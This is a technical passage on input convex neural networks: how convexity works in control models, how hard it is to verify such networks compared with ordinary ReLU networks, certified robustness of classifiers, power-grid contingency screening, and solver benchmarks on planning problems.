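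The cause is the direct connection from the input. Written as an ICNN, h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x − 1, which has a weight of −1 on x. When h is applied a second time, its input is itself a convex prediction, and the negative weight makes that term concave. *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (Wang, Yu and Wu, 2023) gives the stricter rule for predictions over several steps, requiring nonnegative weights on the inputs as well as on the hidden units.

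Under that rule alone, raising a control could never lower a prediction. Chen and colleagues allow such decreases by giving the network both u and −u for each control u. Both are affine in u, so a positive weight on −u can replace a negative weight on u.

In *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control*, Xu, Zhi and Jiang (2026) explain that the same trick fails for predicted states, because if a predicted temperature is convex in the thermostat settings, its negative is generally concave. They therefore add negated copies of the settings only, and prove step by step that every prediction is convex in the settings. The first prediction is convex because the measured history is fixed. Each later prediction is a convex function of the settings and earlier predictions, and it never decreases when those predictions rise, so it is also convex in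 the settings.

This condition suits a building, where a warmer room now usually means a warmer room later, but not a pendulum, where a position to the right now means a position to the left half a swing later. It even excludes the simple linear model s_{t+1} = −0.5s_t + u_t, whose predictions are affine in the controls and therefore convex. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage relative to linear models but argue that it should be small because the controls remain unrestricted and the network also receives several past states.

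Convexity also restricts the planner's goals. An upper limit on a convex predicted temperature leaves a convex set of allowed controls, but a lower limit may not. For example, if the prediction is |u|, requiring it to be at least 1 rules out every control between −1 and 1. In their summer simulations, Xu and colleagues impose only an upper limit and rely mainly on the price of electricity to discourage excessive cooling. They note that this doesn't guarantee a minimum temperature. A penalty for missing a target temperature in either direction can also create false minima.

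Some network designs need more than sign rules to be convex. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a memory from one step to the next and multiplies it by gates, which control how much to keep, but a product of convex functions need not be convex. Wang and colleagues therefore make all gates share the same nonnegative weights, apart from nonnegative scaling factors.

The design is convex in the latest input when the stored memory is fixed, but not always in the whole input sequence. Its equations allow a one-unit network whose memory, after nonnegative inputs x₁ and x₂, is x₁x₂ + x₂. This equals 2 at (0, 2) and 0 at (2, 0), so convexity would require at most 1 at the midpoint (1, 1), but the value there is 2. Convexity fails because the gate, which depends on x₂, multiplies the stored memory, which depends on x₁. A controller that chooses both inputs therefore loses the guarantee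 that every local minimum is global.

Xu and colleagues use a transformer, which processes the whole sequence at once instead of carrying a memory forward. It also multiplies quantities, but both factors in each product are nonnegative, nondecreasing convex functions of the same hidden value. Such a product is convex, so their proof for repeated steps holds.

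## Which properties are easy to prove, and which stay hard?

The minimum of a convex network over a box of inputs is easy to find, so it is easy to check whether the output stays above a given limit throughout the box. Checking whether the output stays below a limit is harder because it depends on the maximum. The maximum lies at a corner of the box, and a box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners. Both checks are hard for an ordinary ReLU network.

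### Why ordinary networks are hard to verify

Researchers usually verify a network by searching for a counterexample, an allowed input whose output violates the property being verified. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verification program *Reluplex* (2017), claimed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Finding one is NP-hard, although checking a proposed one takes only a single run of the network.

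Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the claim was right but the proof had gaps. Like Bolte and colleagues' proof about slopes, the original proof turns a logical formula into a network, but it uses 1 for true and 0 for false, so it has to rule out the inputs in between. It tested each input x by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and x was supposed to be close to 0 or 1 if the result was between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, so it wrongly passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced this test with |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

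They then proved that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with d variables, let each input range from 0 to 1 and compute

N(x) = Σ |x_i − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − t_c).

The second sum has one term per clause. The number t_c adds up the parts of clause c, with x_i for a variable and 1 − x_i for its negation. The first sum reaches its maximum, d/2, only if every input is 0 or 1. At such a corner, each true clause subtracts 0 and each false clause subtracts 1. So N reaches d/2 exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. For "(a or b) and (not a or b)", the network is

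|a − ½| + |b − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − b),

which equals 1, or d/2, at a = 0 and b = 1.

Verification is hard because ReLUs can switch between on and off. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without any ReLUs, verification is a linear program (LP). With K ReLUs, a verifier can solve an LP for each combination of on and off, but there are up to 2ᴷ combinations.

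Verification can stay hard even when a network has few inputs. A verifier can check the network's pieces one by one, but a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units can have on the order of n^(Ld) of them. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this running time is essentially the best possible, under a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. For any fixed depth, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d. Even with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. Approximating the maximum output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

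Their proof for one hidden layer relies on narrow spikes such as ReLU(8t + 1) − 2·ReLU(8t) + ReLU(8t − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. An ICNN can't contain such a spike because it doesn't allow the weight −2. Sälzer and Lange's clauses also need negative weights, so neither proof applies to convex networks.

### Lower limits need one linear program

"Is F at least c everywhere on this box?" is the same question as "Is the minimum of F on this box at least c?" For an ICNN, the LP from the forward pass answers it once the input becomes an unknown. For f on the box from −2 to 3, the LP is

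minimise z

subject to z ≥ p + 2q − 1, z ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≥ 0, q ≥ −x, q ≥ 0 and −2 ≤ x ≤ 3.

The minimum is 0, so f is at least 0 everywhere in the box, and no higher lower bound holds. Any other set defined by linear inequalities can replace the box.

General-purpose verifiers often encode each ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1, which gives a mixed-integer program. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) proves that, when minimising an ICNN's output, these variables can take any value between 0 and 1 without changing the minimum. In an ordinary network, the same change can make the minimum too low, so a true property may appear to fail.

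The LP also supplies a short proof that a user can check without trusting the solver. If the minimum on the box is m, the network has a supporting plane whose lowest value on the box is also m. For f, that plane is the flat line at 0. The user confirms that the dual multipliers are within their caps, then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the plane lower, to find the plane's lowest value. If the property is false, a single input is enough to disprove it.

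### Upper limits can need every corner

Checking whether F is at most c everywhere on this box requires finding its maximum, which occurs at a corner. With all inputs but one held fixed, F is a convex function of the remaining input, so it is highest at one end of that input's range. Moving the input to that end never lowers the output. Doing this for each input in turn leads from any starting point to a corner where F is at least as high.

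The corners of the box from −2 to 3 are its two ends, where f(−2) = 3 and f(3) = 2.

| Property on −2 ≤ x ≤ 3 | True? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| f is at least 0 | Yes | The flat line at 0 supports f |
| f is at least 0.5 | No | f(0) = 0 |
| f is at most 3 | Yes | f is 3 and 2 at the two ends |
| f is at most 2.5 | No | f(−2) = 3 |

With one input, upper limits are as easy to check as lower limits. With 20 inputs, a box has 1,048,576 corners, and with 100 it has about 10³⁰. A verifier may be able to skip many corners in practice, but no known method is fast for every ICNN.

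A small family of convex networks shows why. Take a graph, meaning a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs, and give each point i an input x_i between 0 and 1. Then compute

h(x) = Σ |x_i − x_j|,

with one term for every line. This is an ICNN with one hidden layer, because |x_i − x_j| = ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i) and every weight after the ReLUs is 1.

At a corner, each input is 0 or 1, which splits the points into two groups. A line adds 1 to h if it joins points in different groups and 0 otherwise. So the maximum of h is the largest number of lines that any split can cut. Finding this number, the maximum cut, is NP-hard. A fast way to find the maximum of every ICNN over a box would therefore also find the maximum cut quickly.

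For a triangle, h(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|. Two of the eight corners put all three points in one group and give 0. The other six separate one point from the other two and give 2, so the maximum is 2 and no split cuts all three lines. The minimum of h is 0 for every graph, because every term is 0 when the inputs are equal.

A single corner can prove that h exceeds a limit, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works whenever h stays below the limit, and most experts believe that none exists.

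Convexity still helps a great deal when a network has few inputs. With five inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, the bound on the number of pieces in an ordinary network is on the order of 10³⁰, while a convex network needs 32 forward passes, one for each corner of the input box. Adding layers makes each pass slower but doesn't increase the number of passes.

Someone who mainly needs upper limits can train a concave network, which is a convex network with its output negated. Upper limits then become easy to prove and lower limits become hard. This is only worthwhile if a concave function fits the data.

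### When a lower limit is a condition

The LP works because minimising the output pushes each hidden value down to its true level. If we maximise the output instead, nothing stops the hidden values from growing. In the LP for f, maximising z makes the problem unbounded.

A subtler failure occurs when a problem requires the output to be large. Suppose a user wants the smallest x² for which f(x) is at least 1. The true answer is 1, at x = −1. The LP's constraints only require z to be at least f(x), so a solver can choose x = 0 and z = 1, even though f(0) = 0. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira show that the substitution is safe if a larger output never improves the objective or helps satisfy a constraint.

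For other problems, they add an upper bound computed from the values of f at the corners of the input box. On the box from −2 to 3, the straight line between the corner values is 2.6 − 0.2x. This bound is loose at x = 0, where it allows values up to 2.6. Splitting the box at 0 makes the bound exact there, because 0 becomes a corner of both halves. Their algorithm keeps splitting boxes until the upper and lower bounds are close enough. It splits only on the inputs, not on the hidden units, but with d inputs each box still has 2ᵈ corners.

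### Which sets can be compared?

The inputs where a convex network's output is at most 0 form a convex set, {F ≤ 0}. For f, this set is the interval from −0.5 to 1. If the network is used to mark safe inputs, two questions about this set matter.

One property that is easy to prove is that every input in {F ≤ 0} satisfies known safety limits. If the limits are linear inequalities aᵀx ≤ b, they describe a polyhedron, and a verifier can check each one by maximising aᵀx over {F ≤ 0} and comparing the maximum with b. For an ICNN with ReLU units, each check is an LP. For example, the largest x in f's set is 1 and the smallest is −0.5, so the set lies between −1 and 2.

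The other question is whether {F ≤ 0} contains every input in a given box. It does exactly when the maximum of F on the box is at most 0, so this is hard to check in general. For example, if F(x) = h(x) − k, the set contains the unit cube exactly when no split of the graph cuts more than k lines.

It is easy to prove that a convex network never marks an unsafe input as safe if the safe set is a known polyhedron, but it can be hard to prove that the network marks all safe inputs as safe.

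### Screening a power grid

*Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses the easy direction to check whether an electricity grid could survive the failure of some of its lines. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. Operators want to know whether the planned flows would stay within limits after every combination of failures on a list. The list grows quickly with the number of simultaneous failures considered.

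The input x is the power entering the grid at each node minus the power leaving it. In the standard linear model of power flow, each failure and each line limit gives one inequality a_jᵀx ≤ b_j. Together, these inequalities describe the safe set. The network classifies x as safe if F(x) ≤ 0. A false negative here is an unsafe input that the network classifies as safe.

To rule out false negatives, they compute the largest value z_j of a_jᵀx over {F ≤ 0} for each inequality. If every z_j is at most b_j, there are none. Otherwise, they shrink the network's set by the factor

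r = max_j z_j/b_j,

which means replacing F(x) with F(rx). If F(rx) ≤ 0, then a_jᵀ(rx) ≤ z_j ≤ r·b_j, so a_jᵀx ≤ b_j for every j. The method requires {F ≤ 0} to be bounded and every b_j to be positive. The second condition means that a grid with no power entering or leaving is safely within its limits.

For example, suppose the truly safe inputs run from −0.4 to 0.5, while f marks everything from −0.5 to 1 as safe. The two ratios are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and 1/0.5 = 2, so r = 2. The new set runs from −0.25 to 0.5 and contains no unsafe inputs. It also leaves out the safe inputs between −0.4 and −0.25, which become false alarms.

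Shrinking the set divides its volume by r raised to the number of inputs, so it removes a larger share when there are many inputs. With 26 inputs, r = 1.1 leaves only about a twelfth of the volume. Christianson and colleagues therefore shrink the set at each step during most of training, and account for how the weights affect r. The network can then learn a shape that fits inside the safe set with little shrinking.

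They tested the method on a standard model grid with 39 nodes, allowing up to two lines to fail at once. They left out failures that split the grid or were unsafe in more than 90 per cent of cases. After they removed redundant inequalities, 3,613 remained, in 26 variables. They trained on 10,000 simulated plans and tested on 2,000.

| Method | Unsafe plans classified as safe | Safe plans classified as unsafe |
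|---|---|---|
| Convex network with shrinking | 0%, guaranteed | 2–5% |
| Ordinary network | 1–3% | 0.5–1% |

Screening plans with the convex networks was 10 to 20 times faster than checking every inequality. Training took much more work, because it required solving 3,613 optimisation problems in each of 9,500 rounds. Training is therefore worthwhile only if operators use the network many times on the same grid.

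The ordinary networks raised fewer false alarms. Giving more weight to unsafe plans in training didn't eliminate their false negatives. A stricter threshold might have eliminated them on the test data, but proving that there are none across all plans would be a hard verification problem.

They also used the convex networks to choose plans by replacing the full list of inequalities with the single condition F(rx) ≤ 0. With one hidden layer, this made planning nearly 10 times faster and raised the average cost by at most 0.1 per cent. About 1 per cent more cases had no acceptable plan. With three hidden layers, planning was no faster.

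The guarantee covers every possible plan x, not just the test plans, but it depends on the linear model and on the chosen list of failures. If the real grid behaves differently, an unsafe plan can still pass.

### A safety margin for classifiers

An attacker can search for small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, point out that many attacks aim for only one kind of error. A spammer wants a filter to accept spam, but has no reason to make it reject an honest message. A guarantee can therefore be useful even if it covers only one class, which they call the sensitive class.

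Suppose a convex score F(x) marks an input as spam when it is positive. The tangent bound says that changing x by δ gives a score of at least F(x) + sᵀδ, where s is any supporting slope at x. The worst change of a given size lowers this bound by ‖s‖_* times that size, where ‖s‖_* is the dual norm of s. The score therefore stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < F(x)/‖s‖_*.

The right side is the certified radius. The dual norm depends on how the user measures the size of a change:

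- The L1 size adds up the absolute changes in all inputs. Its dual norm is the largest absolute entry of s.
- The L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance. Its dual norm is the length of s.
- The L∞ size is the largest change in any input. Its dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries of s.

At x = 3, f is 2 and its slope is 1, so the certified radius is 2. This is exact, because f reaches 0 at x = 1. The certified radius can also be smaller than the true distance to a zero. The convex function x + ReLU(2x − 4) equals 5 at x = 3, with slope 3, so its certified radius is 5/3, but the function doesn't reach 0 until x = 0, at a distance of 3.

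The exact radius is the distance to the nearest input with F ≤ 0. Finding that input is a convex problem, and for a pure ReLU ICNN with L1 or L∞ distances it is a linear program. The formula gives a smaller radius but needs only one forward and one backward pass.

For an ordinary network, the formula can give a false guarantee. For example, the score g(x) − 0.5 equals 0.45 at x = 1.1, where its slope is −0.5. The formula therefore gives a radius of 0.9, which would guarantee a positive score from x = 0.2 to x = 2. But the score at x = 0.3 is −0.2.

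### Adding a feature map

With a convex score, the inputs outside the sensitive class always form a convex set. This is a problem if the sensitive class is a cluster and the other class forms a ring around it, because no convex set can contain the ring without the cluster. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore first pass the input through a fixed feature map,

φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|),

where μ is the average input and the absolute value applies to each entry separately. The score is G(φ(x)), where G is convex. It need not be convex in x, but G still has a tangent bound in the features.

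The certified radius becomes

G(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ)·‖s‖_*),

where s is now a slope of G with respect to the features. The number Lip(φ) limits how much the map can magnify a change. Changing one input by t changes two features by at most t each, so the L1 size can double, while the L∞ size stays the same. The values of Lip(φ) are at most 2 for L1, √2 for L2 and 1 for L∞.

For example, take a single input x with μ = 0 and the score 1 − |x|. The score isn't convex in x, but it is affine in the features (x, |x|). At x = 0, the score is 1 and its slope with respect to the features is (0, −1). The L1 formula gives a radius of 0.5 and the L∞ formula gives 1. With a single input, the L1 and L∞ sizes of a change are equal, so the true distance to a score of 0 is 1 in both, and both radii are valid.

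### Results on images and malware

Pfrommer and colleagues tested four tasks: distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s (MNIST), one malware family from 24 others (Malimg), shirts from T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST), and cats from dogs (CIFAR-10). The malware images were 512 × 512 pixels, with each pixel representing one byte of the program. Licensing rules made clean programs hard to share, so the researchers used the most common malware family in their place.

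They compared their method with several others. Randomised smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits through the layers, and splits the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. Cayley networks use layers that cannot increase the L2 distance between two inputs.

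The table gives the average time per input, in seconds.

| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Smoothing with Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 112 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Bound propagation | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Cayley network | 0.0005 | Not tested | 0.045 | 0.044 |

On malware, the convex method was about 38,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing and over 2,000 times faster than bound propagation. Bound propagation was slower even though it ran on a small network with one hidden layer of 200 units and checked only whether one given radius was safe. The Cayley network also produces fast certificates on MNIST without being convex.

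The size of the radii depended on the norm used to measure changes. For L1 changes, the convex networks matched or beat the other methods on all four tasks, and on malware their radii were about 100 times those from smoothing. For L2 changes, their radii were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. For L∞ changes, their radii were comparable to those from smoothing and bound propagation, but a network designed specifically for L∞ did much better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

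The dual norms probably explain much of this pattern. Suppose a network gives a 262,144-pixel image a score of 1, with a slope of 0.001 in every pixel. The L1 radius is the score divided by the largest slope, or 1/0.001 = 1,000. The L∞ radius is the score divided by the sum of the slopes, or 1/262.144 ≈ 0.004.

Each byte's value runs from 0 to 1 after scaling, so an L1 radius of 1,000 on malware means that an attacker could change almost 1,000 bytes in any way without escaping detection. The protection is weaker in practice, because inserting or reordering a few instructions can shift a large part of the file and change far more bytes than that. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

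A large certified radius is of little use if the network often misclassifies the original input. All the methods classified digits and malware accurately, but convex networks had much more trouble telling cats from dogs. Without the feature map or extra training images made by shifting and flipping, an ICNN classified 73.4 per cent of the training images correctly but only 57.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

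The radii also depend on training, which penalized steep slopes in the convex networks. This penalty enlarged the radii but reduced accuracy. The comparison therefore reflects differences in the networks and their training as well as in the certification methods.

### Can the other class have a certificate?

The tangent bound covers only the sensitive class, because it limits only how far the score can fall. Guaranteeing that an honest message's negative score stays negative would require an upper limit on the score. If the attacker can change every input by up to a fixed amount, the allowed changes form a box, and finding the exact upper limit means solving the hard corner problem again.

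The problem is much easier for L1 changes. The set of inputs within L1 distance r of x has only 2d corners, each reached by changing one input by r in one direction. A convex network's maximum over this set lies at a corner, so an image with 784 pixels needs 1,568 forward passes instead of 2⁷⁸⁴. For example, with the score f(x) − 1, x = 0 and r = 0.9, the corners are at ±0.9 and have scores of −1 and −0.2. Both are negative, so the score is negative everywhere between them.

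A looser but faster method uses the network's steepest slope. Froese and colleagues show that the largest L1 rate of change of any input-convex ReLU network can be computed in polynomial time. For ordinary ReLU networks, computing it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

One way to find an ICNN's largest L1 rate of change, K, is to set all its constants to zero and take the highest output when one input is 1 or −1 and the others are 0. This works because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line, so the function is steepest far away, where the constants no longer affect the slope. For f, the constant-free network gives 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, so K = 2. This method fails for the tent ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which has slopes of 1 and −1 but becomes 0 everywhere without its constant.

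If the score at x is −m, it stays negative for every change to x with L1 norm smaller than m/K. For f(x) − 1 at x = 0, this gives a radius of 0.5, while the true distance is 1. With the feature map, this kind of certificate still works if the user halves the radius, but the corner method fails because the score is no longer convex in x.

For other kinds of change, a user can train a separate classifier with the classes reversed. Pfrommer and colleagues trained classifiers for every ordered pair of digits and found that strong certificates for one digit usually went with strong certificates for the other, with exceptions including 1 and 9. The two classifiers can also disagree about an input.

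### Why margins and contexts lose the advantage

Classifiers with many classes usually compute one score per class and choose the highest. Even if two scores F₁ and F₂ are both convex, their margin F₁ − F₂ generally isn't. The function g is an example:

g(x) = [|x| + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2)] − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1).

The margin g is the difference of two convex functions, but is not itself convex. Every ReLU network can be written as a difference of two convex networks, so verifying such margins is as hard as verifying ordinary ReLU networks.

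Pfrommer and colleagues conclude that two convex scores would give no tractable certificate. For L1 changes, this is too pessimistic. The tangent limits how far F₁ can fall, and the steepest slope K₂ of F₂ limits how far F₂ can rise. So the margin stays positive for L1 changes smaller than

(F₁(x) − F₂(x))/(‖s₁‖_* + K₂),

where s₁ is a slope of F₁ at x. This is quick to compute, but K₂ is a worst case over all inputs, so the radius may be very small.

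A better design makes the sensitive class's score convex and all the other scores concave. The margin between the sensitive class and each other class is then convex and has its own certified radius. If an input is classified as sensitive, no change smaller than the smallest of these radii can move it to another class. Pfrommer and colleagues also tried a two-stage system. A convex classifier first separates malware from stand-in clean files, and an ordinary network then identifies the malware family. The system was 96.5 per cent accurate overall, but the certificate covers only the first decision.

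Partially convex networks have a similar limitation. With the context fixed, finding a lower bound on the output still takes one LP. If a property must hold for a range of contexts, the verifier also has to analyse the context path. That path can contain any ordinary network, so the problem can be as hard as verifying one.

In the lane-change model, for example, an LP could prove that no allowed path has an estimated risk below some level in one recorded traffic situation. Proving this for all situations within the error of the car's sensors is harder. A verifier can solve one LP for each situation in a finite list, but the results don't cover the situations in between.

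## How much time does convexity save in exact analysis?

In one planning problem, replacing an ordinary ReLU network with a convex one of the same size cut the solving time from over an hour to less than a tenth of a second. In another, the convex network took nearly eight times as long as the ordinary one. Much of the difference depends on whether the problem favors low or high outputs from the network.

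### One binary variable per unit

A solver can analyse any ReLU network exactly by writing it as a mixed-integer program (MIP). Take one unit, z = ReLU(t), whose argument t ranges from a negative number L to a positive number U. The standard encoding adds a nonnegative number s and a binary variable δ:

t = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ Uδ, 0 ≤ s ≤ −L(1 − δ), δ = 0 or 1.

If δ is 1, s must be 0, so z = t and the unit is on. If δ is 0, z must be 0 and the unit is off. A unit whose argument never changes sign on the input box needs no binary variable.

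To avoid trying every combination of on and off, the solver starts with a relaxation, which lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation is an LP, and its minimum is never above the true minimum because it allows everything the MIP allows. If the gap is too large, the solver branches on a unit by setting its δ to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in the other, then relaxes each copy. It drops any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best solution found so far. Each problem in this search is a node in the search tree.

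### Why the relaxation is loose for g and exact for f

Eliminating δ and s from the relaxation leaves three conditions on the unit's value:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z ≤ U(t − L)/(U − L).

On a graph of z against t, these conditions describe a triangle. Its two lower edges form the ReLU curve, and its upper edge joins the ends of that curve.

The function g subtracts 1.5 times the unit ReLU(x − 1), so minimising g pushes this unit to the upper edge of its triangle relaxation. On the box from −2 to 3, the unit's argument runs from −3 to 2 and the upper edge is 0.4(x + 2). At x = 0 the unit's true value is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to 0.8. The relaxed minimum of g is therefore −1.2, although g never falls below 0.

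Branching on that unit fixes the error. With the unit off, x is at most 1 and the minimum is 0. With the unit on, x is at least 1 and the minimum is 0.5. Three LPs are enough here, but a network with hundreds of such units can need millions.

In f, every weight after a ReLU is positive, so minimising f pushes each unit's output down to the lower edges of its relaxation, where the relaxation agrees with ReLU. The first LP therefore gives the true minimum.

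Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira trained an ordinary ReLU network and a convex one, each with two hidden layers of four units, to approximate x² between −2 and 2. They then fixed x at 401 evenly spaced values and minimised each network's relaxed output. The relaxation substantially underestimated the ordinary network's output but matched the convex network's output at all 401 values.

### When the problem rewards a high output

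The LP is no longer exact when a problem requires a high output, such as finding the smallest x² with f(x) ≥ 1. The binary encoding is still correct, but the solver has to branch.

*Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* compares the LP and binary encodings on scheduling power plants for 24 hours, with a convex network predicting whether each hour's plan is stable. When a low output meant a stable plan, the LP encoding took 0.93 seconds on a 14-node grid and the binary encoding took 2.13. On a 118-node grid, they took 30 and 47 seconds. The relative saving was smaller on the larger grid because the schedule itself has 2,376 binary variables and took 33 seconds to solve even without a network.

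When stability meant a high output, the binary encoding took 18.6 seconds on the small grid. On the large grid, it ran for the full hour allowed and found an acceptable schedule in only 70 per cent of cases. The two versions used different trained networks, so the direction of the stability condition may not explain the whole difference.

Training the network on the negative of the stability measure can avoid the hard direction if the stable plans form a roughly convex set.

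### Branching on inputs instead of units

The branching method of Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira replaces binary variables with the upper bound from the network's values at the corners of the input box. It first solves the LP without this bound, then runs the network at the input from the LP's solution. If the LP's output and the network's agree to within 1 per cent, the method accepts that input. Otherwise it splits the widest input range in half and adds the bound to each half.

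Together, the LP's lower bound and this corner bound provably describe the smallest convex region that contains the network's graph over the box, so no convex relaxation of the network can be tighter. For ordinary ReLU networks, nobody knows an efficient way to describe that region.

The table shows the method's search for the smallest x² with f(x) ≥ 1, starting from the box −2 ≤ x ≤ 3.

| Range of x | Suggested x | Lower bound on x² | True f there | Result |
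|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Split |
| −2 to 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | Split |
| 0.5 to 3 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 0.75 | Cannot beat x = −1 |
| −2 to −0.75 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| −0.75 to 0.5 | None | – | – | f is at most 0.5 here |

Widening the network doesn't add variables to branch on, but the LP includes one variable for each corner of the input box, which means 2,048 for 11 inputs and about 34 million for 25.

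### Choosing food baskets

Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira compared pairs of networks, one ordinary and one convex, with equal numbers of layers and units in three planning problems. They solved each ordinary network with binary variables, and each convex network both with binary variables and with their own method. They used two solvers, the commercial Gurobi and the open-source HiGHS, with a one-hour limit on every run.

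The first problem is to choose the amounts of 25 foods for humanitarian aid and plan their transport at the lowest cost. The basket must meet nutritional standards, and its palatability, as predicted by a network, must be at least 0.5. Palatability was roughly concave in the amounts, so the convex networks were trained to predict its negative. The requirement then became an upper limit on a convex output, which the LP can represent exactly.

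The table gives solving times in seconds. "3 × 50" means three hidden layers of 50 units.

| Network size | Ordinary, HiGHS | Ordinary, Gurobi | Convex with binaries, HiGHS | Convex with binaries, Gurobi | Convex, own method, HiGHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 × 10 | 2.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 × 50 | Over 3,600 | 54 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
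| 3 × 50 | Over 3,600 | Over 3,600 | 2.63 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2 × 100 | Over 3,600 | Over 3,600 | 8.76 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 3 × 100 | Over 3,600 | Over 3,600 | 2.40 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

For the largest ordinary network, neither solver found even one acceptable basket within the hour.

Most of the time saved came from using a convex network, not from the new method. Gurobi solved every convex network in at most 0.12 seconds with the standard binary encoding, even though that encoding doesn't use the network's convexity. HiGHS sometimes took longer. For the 2 × 100 network, its first LP gave the correct optimal value, but it examined 1,375 nodes before finding whole-number values of δ that achieved it.

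The new method always stopped after the first LP, which was fortunate because a single split would have required tens of millions of corner values.

Comparing networks of equal size exaggerates the advantage, though. The smallest ordinary network took less than a second to solve, and its mean squared error on held-out baskets was 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, slightly lower than that of any of the six convex networks (7.8 to 9.7 × 10⁻⁴). A user who needs only the accuracy of the convex networks could therefore avoid the hour-long searches. The two widest ordinary networks were more accurate, with errors of 6.2 and 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, but they were among those that ran out of time. Each error comes from one trained network, so small differences may be due to chance.

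### Routing oil

The second problem is to connect between 6 and 12 oil wells to two collection points and maximise the total flow. Each well has a network that predicts its flow from its pressure. Another network, with four inputs, describes the pressure in the pipes that carry the oil onward. The plan must match the networks' outputs exactly, so an overestimate is no longer harmless, and even the convex networks require a search.

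With Gurobi, the search trees for the convex networks were 10 to 25 times smaller than those for the ordinary ones. For 6 to 11 wells, this made the convex version 7 to 14 times faster to solve. With 12 wells, the convex version took 288 seconds, while the ordinary version reached the one-hour limit. HiGHS found no acceptable plan with the ordinary networks at any size. With convex networks and binary variables, it solved every case up to nine wells.

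Whether the new branching method saved time depended on the solver. With HiGHS it was three to four times faster than the binary encoding, and it also solved the ten-well case. With Gurobi it explored fewer nodes but was much slower, taking 1,232 seconds for ten wells against 88 seconds for the binary encoding. Gurobi took about 17 milliseconds per node with the new method and about half a millisecond with the binary encoding. With 12 wells, the new method didn't finish with either solver.

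The convex networks for the wells were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, although each had only 20 to 26 data points and no separate test set. But the convex pipe network's mean squared error was nine times that of the ordinary network, so its typical error was about three times as large.

Errors like this matter to the final plan. For eight wells, the convex networks gave a best total flow of 1.215, and the ordinary networks gave 1.288. Both numbers estimate the same physical quantity, so at least one of them is wrong by at least 2.9 per cent.

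### Blending wine

The third problem is to buy grapes from several suppliers and blend them into wines at the lowest cost. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units predicts each wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements. The convex and ordinary networks had almost equal errors, at 0.445 and 0.434.

Wine quality was roughly convex in the measurements, while palatability was roughly concave. Both problems require a high score, so the wine problem requires a high output from a convex function, which is the hard case for exact analysis.

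Gurobi solved every problem with up to four blends in less than 0.2 seconds with either network. With five blends and 25 suppliers, it took 26 seconds with the ordinary network and 204 seconds with the convex one. Both relaxations started from a lower bound of 6.243 on the cost. The true minimum was 6.389 with the ordinary network and 6.508 with the convex one, so the solver had to close a gap about twice as large for the convex network. A different pair of trained networks might reverse the result.

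The new branching method found no acceptable blends in this case after an hour. The five networks have 2,048 corners each, which adds 10,240 variables to every LP after the first split. The method's 1 per cent tolerance also makes its answers slightly looser. For a single blend, it returned a cost of 1.255, while the exact minimum for the same network was 1.260.

### Separating the network from the encoding

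These comparisons change the trained function along with the design, so part of any difference in time may come from the particular functions. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by solving the same trained convex networks with both an LP encoding and a binary encoding. Across 100 lane-change problems, the LP encoding of their more accurate network took 0.056 seconds on average, while the binary encoding, with 200 binary variables, took 2.2 seconds. For the simpler network, the times were 0.051 and 1.5 seconds. Removing the binary variables therefore made planning 30 to 40 times faster, and the two encodings reached the same minimum in every case.

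That experiment measures only the benefit of using a convex network's structure. The closest evidence on the benefit of choosing a convex network over an ordinary one is still the three planning problems, which favour convex networks in two respects.

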